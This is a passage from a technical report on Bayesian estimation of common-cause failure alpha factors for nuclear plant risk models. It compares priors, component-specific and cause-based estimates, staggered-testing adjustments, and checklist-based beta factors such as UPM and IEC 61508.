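| 20 failures, none joint | 2005 | 0.0142 | 0.00003 | 0.057 |
| 20 failures, none joint | 2010 | 0.0101 | 0.00003 | 0.039 |
| No failures | 2005 | 0.0407 | 0.00008 | 0.161 |
| No failures | 2010 | 0.0175 | 0.00005 | 0.068 |

The first and third rows have similar means, 0.0162 and 0.0142, but very different spreads. The 95th percentile is about three times the 5th in the first row and more than two thousand times the 5th in the third. The third distribution is also so skewed that its median, 0.0057, is well under half its mean.

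The mean is a reasonable number to put in the fault tree. If only the loss of one pair of pumps matters, the expected probability of that loss is Q_T times the mean of α₂ (under staggered testing, and treating Q_T as known), so the width of the distribution makes no difference. With Q_T at 0.001, the expected probability for the third row is 14 in a million.

This stops being true when the same uncertain number appears twice. Suppose an accident requires joint failures in two separate pairs of pumps, and the analyst uses one α₂ for both. The expected probability then depends on the mean of α₂², which is larger than the square of the mean because if α₂ is high for one pair, it is high for the other too. Multiplying the two means therefore underestimates the probability. The mean of the square is 13% larger than the square of the mean with the full pump record, and 3.2 times as large with 20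 failures, none of them joint.

The 5th percentiles in the last four rows are unreliable. When the first parameter of a beta distribution is below one, the density rises without limit as the value approaches zero, and the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on how steeply it rises. Single failures can't correct this, but one joint failure can. Adding one joint failure to the record of 20 raises the 5th percentile under the 2005 prior from 0.00003 to 0.005, a factor of 200, while the 95th only doubles, to 0.117.

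### What a record without joint failures can show

If "no events" means that a component type has never failed, the record provides no evidence about α₂, because α₂ is a fraction of failures. The posterior for α₂ is therefore the same as the prior. A long record of successful starts still lowers the estimate of Q_T, but it doesn't change the estimate of α₂.

If the type has failed 20 times and never jointly, that is weak evidence about α₂. The chance of seeing no joint failure among 20 is 44% if α₂ is 0.0407 and 70% if it is 0.0175. The evidence favours the lower value by a factor of only 1.6, which is too little to establish which of the two priors had the better mean.

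Without a prior, an analyst who sees 20 failures, none of them joint, can exclude values of α₂ above 0.139, because such values would produce that record less than 5% of the time. The analyst would need 184 single failures in a row to exclude the pump value of 0.0162 by the same test, and 299 to exclude 0.01.

The prior mean moves faster than that. The mean of α₂ halves when the number of real single failures equals the total number of imaginary failures in the prior. That takes about 11 failures for the 2005 prior, 27 for the 2010 prior and 23 for the latest. Cutting the mean to a tenth of its prior value takes nine times as many.

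Joint failures change the mean much more than single failures do. One joint failure, with no other data, triples the mean to 0.123 under the 2005 prior and 0.052 under the 2010 prior. The mean would return to its starting value only after a further 24 single failures of the same component type under the 2005 prior, or 56 under the 2010 prior.

The estimate is therefore very sensitive to one missed connection. Suppose two of the 20 single failures had the same cause, but the plant's reports were too brief for anyone to notice. The correct record would be 18 single failures and one joint failure, and the mean under the 2005 prior would be 0.048 instead of 0.0142. In the full pump record, one missed event would change the estimate by about 13%.

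Agreement between the two priors can also wrongly suggest that the data have settled the estimate. After about 70 single failures and no joint one, their means are within 10% of each other, and after 200 both are about 0.0021. They agree because both priors come from the same construction, which always puts a little under half an imaginary joint failure into the first parameter. With no real joint failures, that fraction is the entire numerator of the mean. A uniform prior, which has one imaginary joint failure and one single, would give 0.0050 after the same 200 failures.

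A fair sensitivity test therefore needs a different kind of prior. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder describe an NRC proposal for such a test. Analysts would choose three component groups, with very sparse, intermediate and plentiful data, and update each group using an existing prior, a noninformative prior and an intermediate prior. They would then put the results into one or two of the NRC's plant models to see whether the choice of prior changed any conclusion about risk.

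### Priors meant for thin data

For pairs of components, α₂ determines α₁, so one distribution covers both. In larger groups, the alpha factors have to share one number of imaginary failures. INL chooses that number by taking a geometric mean, which makes the prior strong.

Kelly and Atwood (2011), in *Finding a Minimally Informative Dirichlet Prior Distribution Using Least Squares*, proposed a different compromise. They keep the prior means and choose the Dirichlet distribution that comes closest, by least squares, to the vague distributions the analyst wanted. Their aim was a prior that responds to sparse data. When the mean of α₁ is near one, the answer is close to a simple formula, where s is the number of imaginary failures and μ₁ is the prior mean of α₁:

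s = 1 / [2 × (1 − μ₁)]

The share of joint failures of any size is 1 − μ₁, and s times that share is always one half. The prior therefore contains half an imaginary joint failure in total, regardless of group size.

This changes almost nothing for pairs. With prior means of 0.0407 and 0.0175, the formula gives 12.3 and 28.6 imaginary failures, and the estimates after 20 single failures are 0.0155 and 0.0103, close to those in the table. The difference is big in larger groups. With the white paper's means, the formula gives 24 imaginary failures for groups of four and 31 for groups of eight, while INL's method gives 85 and 427. Such a prior is designed so that real data can outweigh it quickly.

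The drawback is that half an imaginary joint failure is divided among all sizes of joint failure. For groups of four with the white paper's means, the share for the loss of all four is 0.09 of an event. The mean of α₄ is still 0.0038, but the median is about 0.000014, so the mean comes almost entirely from a small probability of much larger values.

Kelly and Atwood tested the prior on a group of four components with 36 failures, 35 single and one double. They assumed prior means of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, which gives s = 10. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) compares the result with those from two standard noninformative priors. The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure of each size, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a failure of each size.

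| Prior | Imaginary failures | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ | α₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Atwood | 10 | 0.967 | 0.028 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 0.934 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Uniform | 4 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

(The Jeffreys row is a recalculation, because the values printed in the 2013 paper don't add up to one.)

The three priors give fairly similar estimates of α₁, which has 35 events, but for α₄, which has none, the highest estimate is 23 times the lowest. According to Troffaes and colleagues, Kelly and Atwood thought their own prior had too much influence when a count was zero.

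The two noninformative priors are not neutral, however, because before any data both make the loss of all four components as likely as the failure of one, which nobody who works with this equipment believes. They contain few imaginary failures, but too many of those are multiple failures. For the pair of pumps with 20 single failures, the Jeffreys prior gives an α₂ of 0.024 and the uniform prior gives 0.045, which is higher than the 2005 prior's value before any data.

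All Dirichlet priors also share a weakness in that, once the prior is fixed, the model treats the sizes of failure as unrelated categories. In the group of four, the one double failure slightly lowers the estimate of α₄, from 0.00111 to 0.00109, because it adds to the denominator but not the numerator. An engineer would more likely read a double failure as a sign that the components share a vulnerability, and become more worried about losing all four. INL's mapping links the sizes only before the update.

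### Reporting a range of priors

If the answer depends on the prior and nobody can defend one prior over another, the analyst can use many and report the range. This is what Troffaes and colleagues propose. (Kelly is an author of both papers.) They write the posterior mean as:

E(αₖ) = (nₖ + s × tₖ) / (N + s)

Here tₖ is the prior mean of αₖ, s is again the number of imaginary failures, and N is the number of real ones. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit for each tₖ and for s, then calculates the smallest and largest posterior means that the limits allow.

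Few people have an intuition about s, so the method sets its limits by asking an engineer two questions. The upper limit is the number of single failures in a row it would take to halve the engineer's highest estimate of the chance of a joint failure. The lower limit is the number of joint failures in a row it would take to halve the engineer's lowest estimate of the chance of a single failure. Troffaes and colleagues suggest an upper limit of 10 and a lower limit of 1. They also tried fixing s at 2, a common choice in this kind of model, but rejected it because the estimates for sizes with no events fell towards zero too fast.

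In the group of four, limits of 1 and 10 on s with the original prior means give a range of 0.00014 to 0.00109 for α₄. The top of the range equals Kelly and Atwood's answer, because they used an s of 10. It is far below the 0.013 and 0.025 from the noninformative priors, since those start from prior means that the analyst has excluded. The range reflects uncertainty about how fast to learn from the data, but it includes uncertainty about the prior means only to the extent that the analyst allows for it.

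For the pumps, the means of the 2005 and 2010 priors can serve as the limits for t₂, again with s between 1 and 10:

| Method | No failures | 20 failures, none joint | 462 failures, 7.25 joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 prior | 0.0407 | 0.0142 | 0.0162 |
| 2010 prior | 0.0175 | 0.0101 | 0.0158 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.0167 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.0178 |
| Set of priors | 0.0175–0.0407 | 0.0008–0.0136 | 0.0157–0.0162 |

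The middle column shows the method's strengths and a flaw. The range is wide, as it should be after only 20 failures, but its lower end, 0.0008, is less than a twentieth of the lowest prior mean. When the observed fraction falls outside the analyst's limits, the method treats this as a conflict between prior and data and widens the range by using the small value of s at that end. An observed fraction of zero is below any positive limit, so every record without joint failures counts as a conflict. Yet with α₂ at 0.0175, a record of 20 failures has no joint failure 70% of the time, so such a record is unsurprising. Setting the lower limit for t₂ at zero, as Troffaes and colleagues do in a second version, avoids this problem, but then the lower end of the range stays at zero until a joint failure occurs.

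The last column gives ranges of means, so a narrow range doesn't mean that α₂ is known precisely. The range of 0.0157 to 0.0162 shows that the choice of prior no longer matters, but chance variation in a count of seven still leaves α₂ anywhere from about 0.008 to 0.027. Troffaes and colleagues left intervals that account for this variation to later work. An analyst can partly account for it by taking the highest 95th percentile in the set, which is about 0.056 for the record of 20 failures.

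The same approach extends to Q_T. In an example with invented but realistic numbers, two power lines had 11 failures in 12 years, including three double failures. With limits on both the failure rate of a line and the share of double failures, the estimated rate of losing both lines is between 0.19 and 0.24 a year.

### Fractional counts

The multinomial likelihood gives the probability of whole numbers of events, so a count of 7.2523 joint pump failures does not strictly fit it. The update can still be computed because α₂ can be raised to a fractional power. The meaning of the posterior's width is less clear, because the formula treats a count of 7.25 as if it came from about seven clear events. The fractions have two sources, which push the error in opposite directions.

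When it is unclear what happened in an event, using an averaged impact vector makes the formula understate the uncertainty. The effect is small for a single report. If the analyst adds one report with the vector (1.8, 0.1) to the 20 single failures, updating the 2005 prior with these fractions gives a 95th percentile of 0.061. Updating separately for each reading of the report and weighting the results by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.066.

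Mapping down has the reverse effect, making the published interval wider than it needs to be if components are as interchangeable as the method assumes. A double failure in a group of four counts as one-sixth of a joint failure in a pair, so six such events add up to one. The update treats that sum as a single observation, with a chance error of about 100%, but plants observed six events, and a count of six has a chance error of about 40%.

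Without the individual events, nobody can tell which effect is larger for the pumps. INL's example also gives counts for groups of three, where n₃ is 3.4067 and the posterior mean of α₃ is 0.0051. These counts come from the same reports, converted to a different group size (the 664.36 independent failures are exactly 1.5 times the number for pairs), so the estimate for groups of three does not independently confirm the one for pairs.

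### If the counts keep falling

Because the counts are falling, Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method. At the 2017–2020 rate, a 15-year window would contain about 49 common-cause events across all component types and group sizes.

If a future record for the pumps had a tenth as many single and joint failures as the example, it would contain 46 failures, 0.73 of them joint. The two priors would then give estimates of 0.0204 and 0.0163, a gap of 25% instead of 3%, and the 90% range under the 2005 prior would run from 0.0015 to 0.057. The estimate would again depend heavily on the prior.

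The situation would be quite different if joint failures disappeared while single failures continued. With 455 single failures and no joint ones, both priors give an α₂ of about 0.001, with a 95th percentile of 0.0038. The relative uncertainty would be large, but the analyst would know that α₂ was small, which is usually enough for a risk assessment. Ma and colleagues base their warning on a table of common-cause events alone, but whether a component type needs a new method depends at least as much on how many single failures it still has.

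Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes the 15-year window as a compromise between recent performance and sufficient data. A longer window could include more events, but it would also bring back the older plant conditions that INL has been trying to exclude.

The other is to combine more kinds of equipment. The 2010 white paper ends by recommending that analysts divide the data less finely where a category has too few events, and merge similar categories on engineering and environmental grounds. Merging narrows the posterior, but it has the same drawback as the industry-wide pool if the merged components have different alpha factors.

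## Separate values for components and causes

The more the component types in a pool differ, the more the pooled estimate can mislead the analyst. Suppose joint failures make up 1% of all failures for one component type and 2% for the whole pool. The pooled estimate is twice the true value for that type, however many events the pool contains. An estimate from the type's own record avoids this bias, but if the record contains only 100 failures, the analyst should expect one joint failure and could easily see none or two. Splitting the pool helps when component types differ by more than the chance error in the smaller records.

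INL has split its data in two ways, by type of component and by cause of failure.

### Five priors instead of one

In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) divided the common-cause events from 1997 to 2015 among pumps, valves, strainers, generators and "other" equipment, such as circuit breakers and battery chargers. They then built a prior for each category using the same procedure INL had used for the generic prior.

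| Category | Common-cause events | Mean α₂, pairs | Mean α₄, fours | Imaginary failures in the prior, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 47 | 0.0112 | 0.0009 | 43 |
| Valves | 123 | 0.0354 | 0.0030 | 13 |
| Strainers | 51 | 0.0968 | 0.0099 | 3.6 |
| Generators | 15 | 0.0079 | 0.0008 | 62 |
| Other | 33 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 | 52 |
| Generic prior | 268 | 0.0205 | 0.0025 | 23 |

For groups of two to four components, the means for pumps, generators and other equipment are roughly 40–70% below the generic means, and the means for valves are 20–100% above them. Zhang and colleagues summarize the strainer means as two to three times higher, but in their tables for these group sizes, the strainer means are 3.5 to 4.7 times the generic values.

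Chance is unlikely to explain the low value for pumps. After conversion to pairs, the pump record has 1,228 failures, of which 13.8 are joint, compared with about 25 expected at the generic rate.

The last column of the table is harder to defend. INL's method gives a stronger prior to any category with a lower mean, so generators, which have the fewest events, get the strongest prior, and valves, which have the most events, get one of the weakest.

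Small pools also make the curve for complete events less reliable. For pumps, the only complete events occurred in groups of two and three. Zhang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to those two points and left out the group sizes that had no complete event. None of the 14 events in groups of four was complete, but the curve adds 1.57 complete failures for that group size, about two-thirds of the total used to estimate α₄. Without that addition, α₄ would be about 0.0003 instead of 0.0009. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the regression has too few points and say future work should address this.

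The categories still group different kinds of component together. The published parameters imply about 0.25 joint failures out of 176 for motor-operated valves that fail to open or close, and 1.5 out of 35 for air-operated valves in auxiliary feedwater systems. The counts are small, but the fractions differ by a factor of about 30, and both kinds of valve start from the same prior.

### How far plant data narrow the gaps

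The table compares estimates of α₂ from the 2006–2020 data under the generic prior with those under the component-specific prior. The failure counts are approximate because they come from subtracting the prior parameters from the updated ones.

| Component and type of failure | Failures (joint) | α₂, generic prior | α₂, specific prior | Gap between priors | Gap after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
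| Motor-operated valves, fail to open or close | 176 (0.25) | 0.0036 | 0.0037 | +73% | +2% |
| Diesel generators, fail to start | 155 (1.0) | 0.0083 | 0.0069 | −61% | −17% |
| Motor-driven pumps, all systems, fail to start | 146 (1.35) | 0.0108 | 0.0097 | −45% | −10% |
| Air-operated valves, auxiliary feedwater, fail to open or close | 35 (1.5) | 0.0338 | 0.0406 | +73% | +20% |
| Traveling screens, plugged | 18 (5.5) | 0.146 | 0.271 | +372% | +86% |
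| Motor-driven pumps, auxiliary feedwater, fail to start | 17 (1.0) | 0.0365 | 0.0246 | −45% | −33% |
| Safety valves, fail to open | 0.7 (0.05) | 0.0220 | 0.0373 | +73% | +69% |

The gap almost disappears for motor-operated valves because they have 176 failures, but nearly all of it remains for safety valves, which have less than one failure after weighting and conversion.

The update can even reverse which prior gives the higher estimate. For groups of four, the valve prior has a higher mean α₄ than the generic prior, 0.0030 against 0.0025, yet it gives motor-operated valves a posterior mean about 21% lower. The data for these valves include no event in which all four failed, so the numerator of the posterior mean comes entirely from the prior. The valve prior contributes 0.17 of an imaginary event and the generic prior 0.23. The valve prior had the higher mean because its denominator was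 smaller, a difference that hardly matters once the analyst adds several hundred real failures to each denominator.

The two rows for motor-driven pumps show how dividing the data further makes estimates less reliable. Auxiliary feedwater pumps have one joint failure among about 17, so their estimated α₂ is two and a half times that of motor-driven pumps in general. One event is too few to tell whether these pumps are really more vulnerable.

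Reusing events is also a bigger problem when the pool is narrow. Motor-driven pumps supplied 45 of the 47 events behind the pump prior, so agreement between that prior and the motor-driven pump data is weak confirmation. However, counting these events twice adds little false precision, because each pooled failure has only about 1/29 of its normal weight in the prior for pairs.

### What one failure implies about the next

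An average α₂ is enough to estimate a plant's long-term risk. But after an actual failure, the NRC may need to use its Significance Determination Process to judge how serious the operator's lapse was. Its analysts set the failed component to "failed" in the plant model, calculate the increase in risk, and apply it over the time the fault existed. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) normally includes the repair time in that period.

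If one of two pumps has failed, the model also needs a new probability for the other. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For a pair under non-staggered testing, the probability that the event was a joint failure, given that pump A failed, is:

P(joint failure | A failed) = Q₂ / Q_T = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂)

INL's α₂ for motor-driven pumps that fail to start is 0.0107, which gives a probability of 2.1% that the second pump has failed too. Before the first failure was known, with Q_T at 0.001, the probability of losing both pumps from a shared cause was 21 in a million, so learning that one has failed multiplies it by a thousand. The 2.1% doesn't depend on Q_T and is nearly proportional to α₂.

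The Bäckström and colleagues paper describes three possible treatments of the other pump:

- If the analyst knows that the fault was confined to pump A, pump B keeps its ordinary failure probability of 0.001.
- If a shared cause is possible, the analyst uses the conditional probability, about 2% here.
- If the analyst sets every joint event involving A to "failed", B counts as certainly failed too.

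The last treatment suits the loss of a whole system but is very conservative for one pump. In live risk monitoring, even the conditional value can raise the calculated risk enough to stop the plant from operating. The risk-monitoring software that Bäckström and colleagues describe therefore lets staff record a successful test of the other pump and reset that pump's failure probability to its ordinary value.

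The formula is harder to extend to cases where two components have already failed. Bäckström and colleagues suggest approximating the chance that a larger joint failure has occurred by dividing its probability by that of the two-component failure. For a group of four with α₂ = 0.0242, α₃ = 0.0107 and α₄ = 0.00389, this gives a 96% chance that all four have failed. That is too high because the denominator includes only events that disabled exactly those two components. Adding the triple and quadruple failures that would also have disabled them lowers the result to 29%. Their software does not offer this calculation, which they consider too rarely needed.

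NUREG-2225 explains why the NRC includes potential joint failures in its Significance Determination Process. When one pump fails, a second pump that still works may have the same fault. At Millstone 3, the two pumps had the same unnecessary trip but shut down inconsistently, so one successful start would not have shown that a pump was sound. The NRC accepts that uncertainties in its current modeling could lead it to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure in these assessments.

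Industry objects that the ordinary α₂ averages over causes unrelated to the failure. In its view, an estimate for a pump disabled by humid air shouldn't include joint failures from design errors.

### Dividing the alpha factor by cause

Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, evaluated several models from the University of Maryland and recommended the causal alpha factor model for answering this objection. It divides failures into five cause groups: component (such as wear), design, environment, human and other. For cause i, the causal alpha factor is:

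αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nₜ,ᵢ

Here nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events with that cause in which exactly k components failed, and nₜ,ᵢ is the number of all failure events with that cause. The weight γᵢ is the cause's share of all failure events, nₜ,ᵢ / nₜ. The ordinary alpha factor is then the weighted average of the causal ones:

αₖ = Σ γᵢ × αₖ,ᵢ, summed over the five causes

Updating each group with its own prior breaks this equality, so INL rescales the results to restore it.

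For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give causal α₂ values of 0.0152 for design, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environment. All three are above the overall value of 0.0107. The causal values don't add up to the overall value because each has its own denominator. The overall value is an average, so it must lie between the highest and lowest values across all the cause groups. The table uses invented failure counts, and invented α₂ values for the component and other groups, to show how an average of 0.0107 can arise.

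| Cause | Failure events | Joint failures | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 80 | 2.78 | 0.0347 |
| Human | 150 | 2.91 | 0.0194 |
| Design | 150 | 2.28 | 0.0152 |
| Component | 420 | 2.31 | 0.0055 |
| Other | 200 | 0.42 | 0.0021 |
| All | 1,000 | 10.70 | 0.0107 |

Wear in one pump, unlike humid air, often leaves the other working, so the component group contributes many single failures and few joint ones.

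Knowing the cause can therefore make the assessment stricter. Under non-staggered testing, the chance that the second pump has also failed rises from 2.1% to 3.0% if the cause is design, 3.8% if it is human error and 6.7% if it is environmental. Industry's objection is correct in principle, but for this equipment, accounting for the cause would often count against the operator, because many of the lapses that the NRC assesses are likely to be human errors.

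The direction of the correction varies with the equipment. Ma and colleagues report that, depending on the component and type of failure, the human factor for pairs ranges from about 0.1 to 2 times the overall α₂, and the environment factor ranges from about 1 to 16 times.

### Weaknesses in the cause codes

These estimates depend on how accurately INL's analysts record causes. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examined the cause codes for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, and the reactor supplier Westinghouse in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*. Their main criticism is that the database allows only one cause for each failure. The failure of the pump with the unsealed control cabinet had an environmental proximate cause but also involved human error, so either code could apply. With the pump values above, the chance that a second pump has also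 failed is 6.7% under one code and 3.8% under the other.

INL codes each joint event and each of its component failures separately, and these codes can also conflict. Wishart and colleagues list five events where they do. In one, the cause is coded as a construction error for the joint event but as an inadequate procedure for both components. Two of the five conflicts are harmless here because both codes belong to the same cause group, but the other three involve codes from different groups.

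Failures with unknown causes distort the estimates more systematically. Only 2 common-cause events have the "unknown" code, compared with 437.6 single failures. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts investigate joint failures more closely, or that reports on them contain more detail. If so, many single failures that belong in the design, human or environment groups are missing from those groups' denominators, which makes their causal factors too high. Part of the difference between the causal values and the overall α₂ may therefore come from the coding.

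Wishart and colleagues also question whether some events belong in the data. From 2006 to 2020, extreme environmental stress caused 21 common-cause events and 63.6 single failures, which gives an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the generic prior mean. Debris that blocks a plant's cooling water intake can both force the reactor to shut down and disable the equipment needed afterwards. An ordinary alpha factor treats that equipment failure as a random event that could follow any kind of shutdown. Wishart and colleagues would model it as a consequence of the debris instead.

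They would also remove setpoint failures, which account for 53 of the 164 common-cause events in those years, because a device that acts slightly outside its limits may still do its job. INL already leaves these failures out of its priors and most of its estimates. Removing both kinds would leave about 90 events over 15 years, or six a year. The remaining events would be more relevant, but there would be even fewer to divide among causes.

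Many causal estimates are already too uncertain to be useful. About a quarter have an error factor (usually the 95th percentile divided by the median) above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues propose dropping every estimate with an error factor above 20 and using another method, such as expert judgment, where a model needs a value. This rule would also remove estimates that don't involve causes. For example, the generic prior for losing all eight components in a group has an error factor of more than 1,000, mainly because its median is close to zero.

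To address the coding, they also suggest four cause groups (design, component, maintenance and operations) and fractional codes, so that a worn part that maintenance staff should have replaced would count as half component and half maintenance. This would let an analyst record both the humidity and the unsealed cabinet, but INL would have to review every failure again, including single failures.

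### Diesel generators under staggered testing

The testing scheme can also distort a component's alpha factors. In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026), who works for the power company Vistra, re-estimated them for emergency diesel generators. Plants usually stagger their tests of these generators, testing one at a time, and if one is inoperable, their operating rules require a check of the other within 24 hours. Staggered tests give extra chances to find joint failures, so Degonish corrects for this by dividing each nₖ by k before calculating the alpha factors.

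For pairs of components, the record of failures to start contains 145.4 single failures and one joint failure in 2009. With the generic prior, the usual estimate of α₂ is (0.469 + 1) / (22.87 + 146.4), or 0.00868. Counting the joint failure as half a failure reduces the estimate to 0.00574. For failures to run, the same adjustment reduces it from 0.00911 to 0.00573.

Analysts should not use this adjustment with the staggered formula, because that would correct for the testing scheme twice. Degonish recommends using the adjusted values in the non-staggered formula. However, the joint probabilities he printed are half what that formula gives, apparently because he left out the factor k. The table shows the recalculated results for Q_T = 0.00222.

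| Method | α₂ | Both generators fail to start, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| Usual α₂, non-staggered formula | 0.00868 | 38.2 |
| Adjusted α₂, non-staggered formula | 0.00574 | 25.3 |
| Usual α₂, staggered formula | 0.00868 | 19.3 |

The adjustment corrects an overestimate in models that use the non-staggered formula for generators. A model that already uses the staggered formula gives an even lower answer. The last two rows differ only because Degonish halves the real joint failure but not the 0.469 imaginary joint failures in the prior. Halving those too makes the two answers agree, but whether that is right depends on how plants tested the equipment whose data went into the prior, and they used a mixture of testing schemes.

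Degonish also used the generic prior, although the generator prior has a much lower mean. Combining the generator prior with his adjusted counts would give an α₂ of about 0.0048, a little over half the usual estimate. That figure would still depend on a single event in 15 years.

### Which values INL and the NRC prefer

Ma and colleagues, who include NRC staff, prefer to use the estimates from component-specific priors in both the standard plant models and event assessments. The causal factors combine data from dissimilar components and failure types, and their cause groups often don't match the lapse the NRC is assessing. Ma and colleagues consider the resulting uncertainties larger than those in the component-specific estimates. The NRC is still evaluating the causal factors for event assessments but plans no further research on them.

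Dividing the events by both component and cause would avoid mixing components, but five component categories and five causes make 25 pools. The 269 events would average fewer than 11 per pool, and the generator pools would average only three.

INL plans to use the component-specific priors in its 2011–2025 update. In July 2026, Ma and colleagues described that update as still to come, and the latest available values are from the 2006–2020 data. When the new estimates appear, values for pumps and generators will probably fall and values for strainers will probably rise, even if the equipment performs as before. Anyone looking for a trend will first need to recalculate the old estimates with the new priors.

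## Assigning values by judgement when there are no events

INL can produce all of these estimates because the equipment has a history, even if it is only a few failures. There is no such history for a new pump design or for a digital controller that no plant has run. The generic prior would still supply an alpha factor, but it would be based on older equipment, so somebody has to judge whether the new equipment is likely to behave the same way.

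### Screening values

The approach that takes the least work is to start with a beta factor of 0.1, the cautious value the IAEA suggests for a first pass. The analyst applies it to every component group, solves the fault trees, and ranks the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. The analyst then studies in detail the groups that appear in the top combinations and keeps 0.1 for the rest. The IAEA sets no fixed cut-off for the top combinations. If many combinations have about the same probability, refining the top one hardly changes the total.

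The IAEA also accepts 0.1 as a final value for many components with little or no data. It reasons that such components seldom fail and so contribute little to the risk. That reasoning holds for a valve that has worked for decades, but not for new equipment, which has no recorded failures because nobody has used it yet. The IAEA suggests testing how much the choice matters by using 0.2 as a reasonable worst case and zero as the best case.

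American data from before and after the IAEA's 1992 advice give some idea of how cautious 0.1 is. For a pair of components tested together, beta equals 2α₂ / (1 + α₂), which gives these values:

| Source of α₂ for pairs | α₂ | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| First generic prior, 1980–1995 data | 0.0470 | 0.090 |
| Latest generic prior, 1997–2015 data | 0.0205 | 0.040 |
| Pump prior | 0.0112 | 0.022 |
| Valve prior | 0.0354 | 0.068 |
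| Strainer prior | 0.0968 | 0.18 |
| Traveling screens, plugged | 0.271 | 0.43 |

In 1992, 0.1 was close to the industry average. It is now a cautious value, at least for pumps and valves. It is too low for strainers, and for traveling screens even the worst case of 0.2 is less than half the estimate. The IAEA partly anticipated this, since it tells analysts to check that the fault tree includes blocked strainers as separate events.

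A beta of 0.1 can also be too low when the plant needs most of its components. Suppose four pumps have a Q_T of 0.001 and the alpha factors used earlier for groups of four (0.0242, 0.0107 and 0.00389). If one pump is enough, only the loss of all four matters. The screening value puts the probability of that at 100 in a million, and the alpha factors put it at about 15 in a million with non-staggered testing. But if the plant needs three pumps, losing any two is enough to cause an accident. The beta factor model still gives 100 in a million, because the only joint failure it includes is the loss of all four, while the alpha factors give about 147. The IAEA warns about this error in systems with many components that lose their function after only a few failures.

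Estimation is difficult when a system fails only if many components fail together, because nobody has seen that happen. Some boiling water reactors have about 14 safety relief valves, and the plant loses the ability to reduce pressure only if many of them stay shut. The IAEA describes one assessment that included an argument for a lower probability than usual. The plant rebuilt a third of the valves at each refueling, so the valves were in three different stages of wear, and past failures had mostly come from gradual deterioration.

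The argument is sensible, but the corrosion at Limerick 1 in 2000 was also gradual, and it affected 12 of 14 valves. Rebuilding in thirds protects against wear that takes longer than the interval between rebuilds, but much less against corrosion that starts soon after a valve goes back into service.

### Scoring the design

Checklists replace the single generic value with one that depends on the design. The Unified Partial Method, a British procedure from 1993, has the assessor rate a system on eight factors. Each rating has a fixed score, and the beta factor is the sum of the scores divided by 50,000. Each full step up in quality cuts a factor's score to roughly a quarter.

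The table applies the method to the two standby pumps from the start of the report. The ratings are invented, but the scores assigned to them come from the method. In the first case, both pumps are in one room with no barrier between them. In the second, the plant has moved one pump to a separate room.

| Factor | Worst possible score | Same room | Separate rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 1,750 | 1,750 | 1,750 |
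| Separation | 2,400 | 2,400 | 140 |
| Understanding of the design | 1,750 | 100 | 100 |
| Analysis of possible failures | 1,750 | 425 | 425 |
| Operator interaction | 3,000 | 720 | 720 |
| Safety culture and training | 1,500 | 90 | 90 |
| Control of the environment | 1,750 | 425 | 425 |
| Environmental testing | 1,200 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 15,100 | 5,980 | 3,720 |
| Beta factor | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.074 |

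With Q_T at 0.001, the move lowers the chance of losing both pumps from 120 to 74 in a million. The table also shows the designer that the next thing to work on is the use of identical pumps, which now accounts for almost half of the total.

Because the method adds the scores together, one bad factor sets a minimum for beta. If the pumps stay in the same room, beta cannot fall below 0.048, however good the other factors are. In reality, one defence can partly offset a weakness in another. Replacing one pump with a sealed model that tolerates humid air would make the shared room less dangerous, but the room's score would stay the same.

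The floor on beta for identical pairs is a bigger problem. The method gives the worst redundancy score to any two identical components when only one is needed, so beta is 0.036 even with perfect ratings on the other seven factors. INL's α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start corresponds to a beta of 0.021, so the checklist can't give even the best pair of identical pumps a value as low as the American average. The scores may have suited the equipment of the early 1990s, when joint failures made up a larger share of all failures.

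The other widely used checklist is in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Its Annex D lists questions under headings such as separation, diversity, procedures, training and environmental control. One question is whether the channels, the redundant copies of the system, are in separate cabinets. A satisfactory answer earns points in two columns, X and Y. Measures in the X column work better when the system tests itself frequently, because a self-test can catch the failure of one channel before a second channel fails.

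For failures that self-tests don't detect, the score is X + Y. For those that they do detect, it is X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z goes up to 2 for thorough and frequent tests. The assessor then reads beta from a table:

| Score | Beta, controllers | Beta, sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

In one of the standard's examples, two well-separated controllers of different design score 33.5 points in X and 25.5 in Y. The total of 59 gives a beta of 2% for undetected failures. With the best self-tests, the score for detected failures is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, which gives a beta of 0.5%. Two similar controllers without the separation score 17.5 and 22, which gives 5% for undetected failures and 1% for detected ones. Diversity accounts for 14.5 points of the 19.5-point difference between the two designs' totals,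 and separation accounts for the other five.

Because each beta value covers a band of scores, losing a few points can leave beta unchanged or raise it sharply, depending on the starting score. Training and safety culture earn five points in these examples. If the owner of the diverse system stopped training its staff, the score would fall from 59 to 54 and beta would still be 2%. The same change in a system that started with 46 points would raise beta to 5%.

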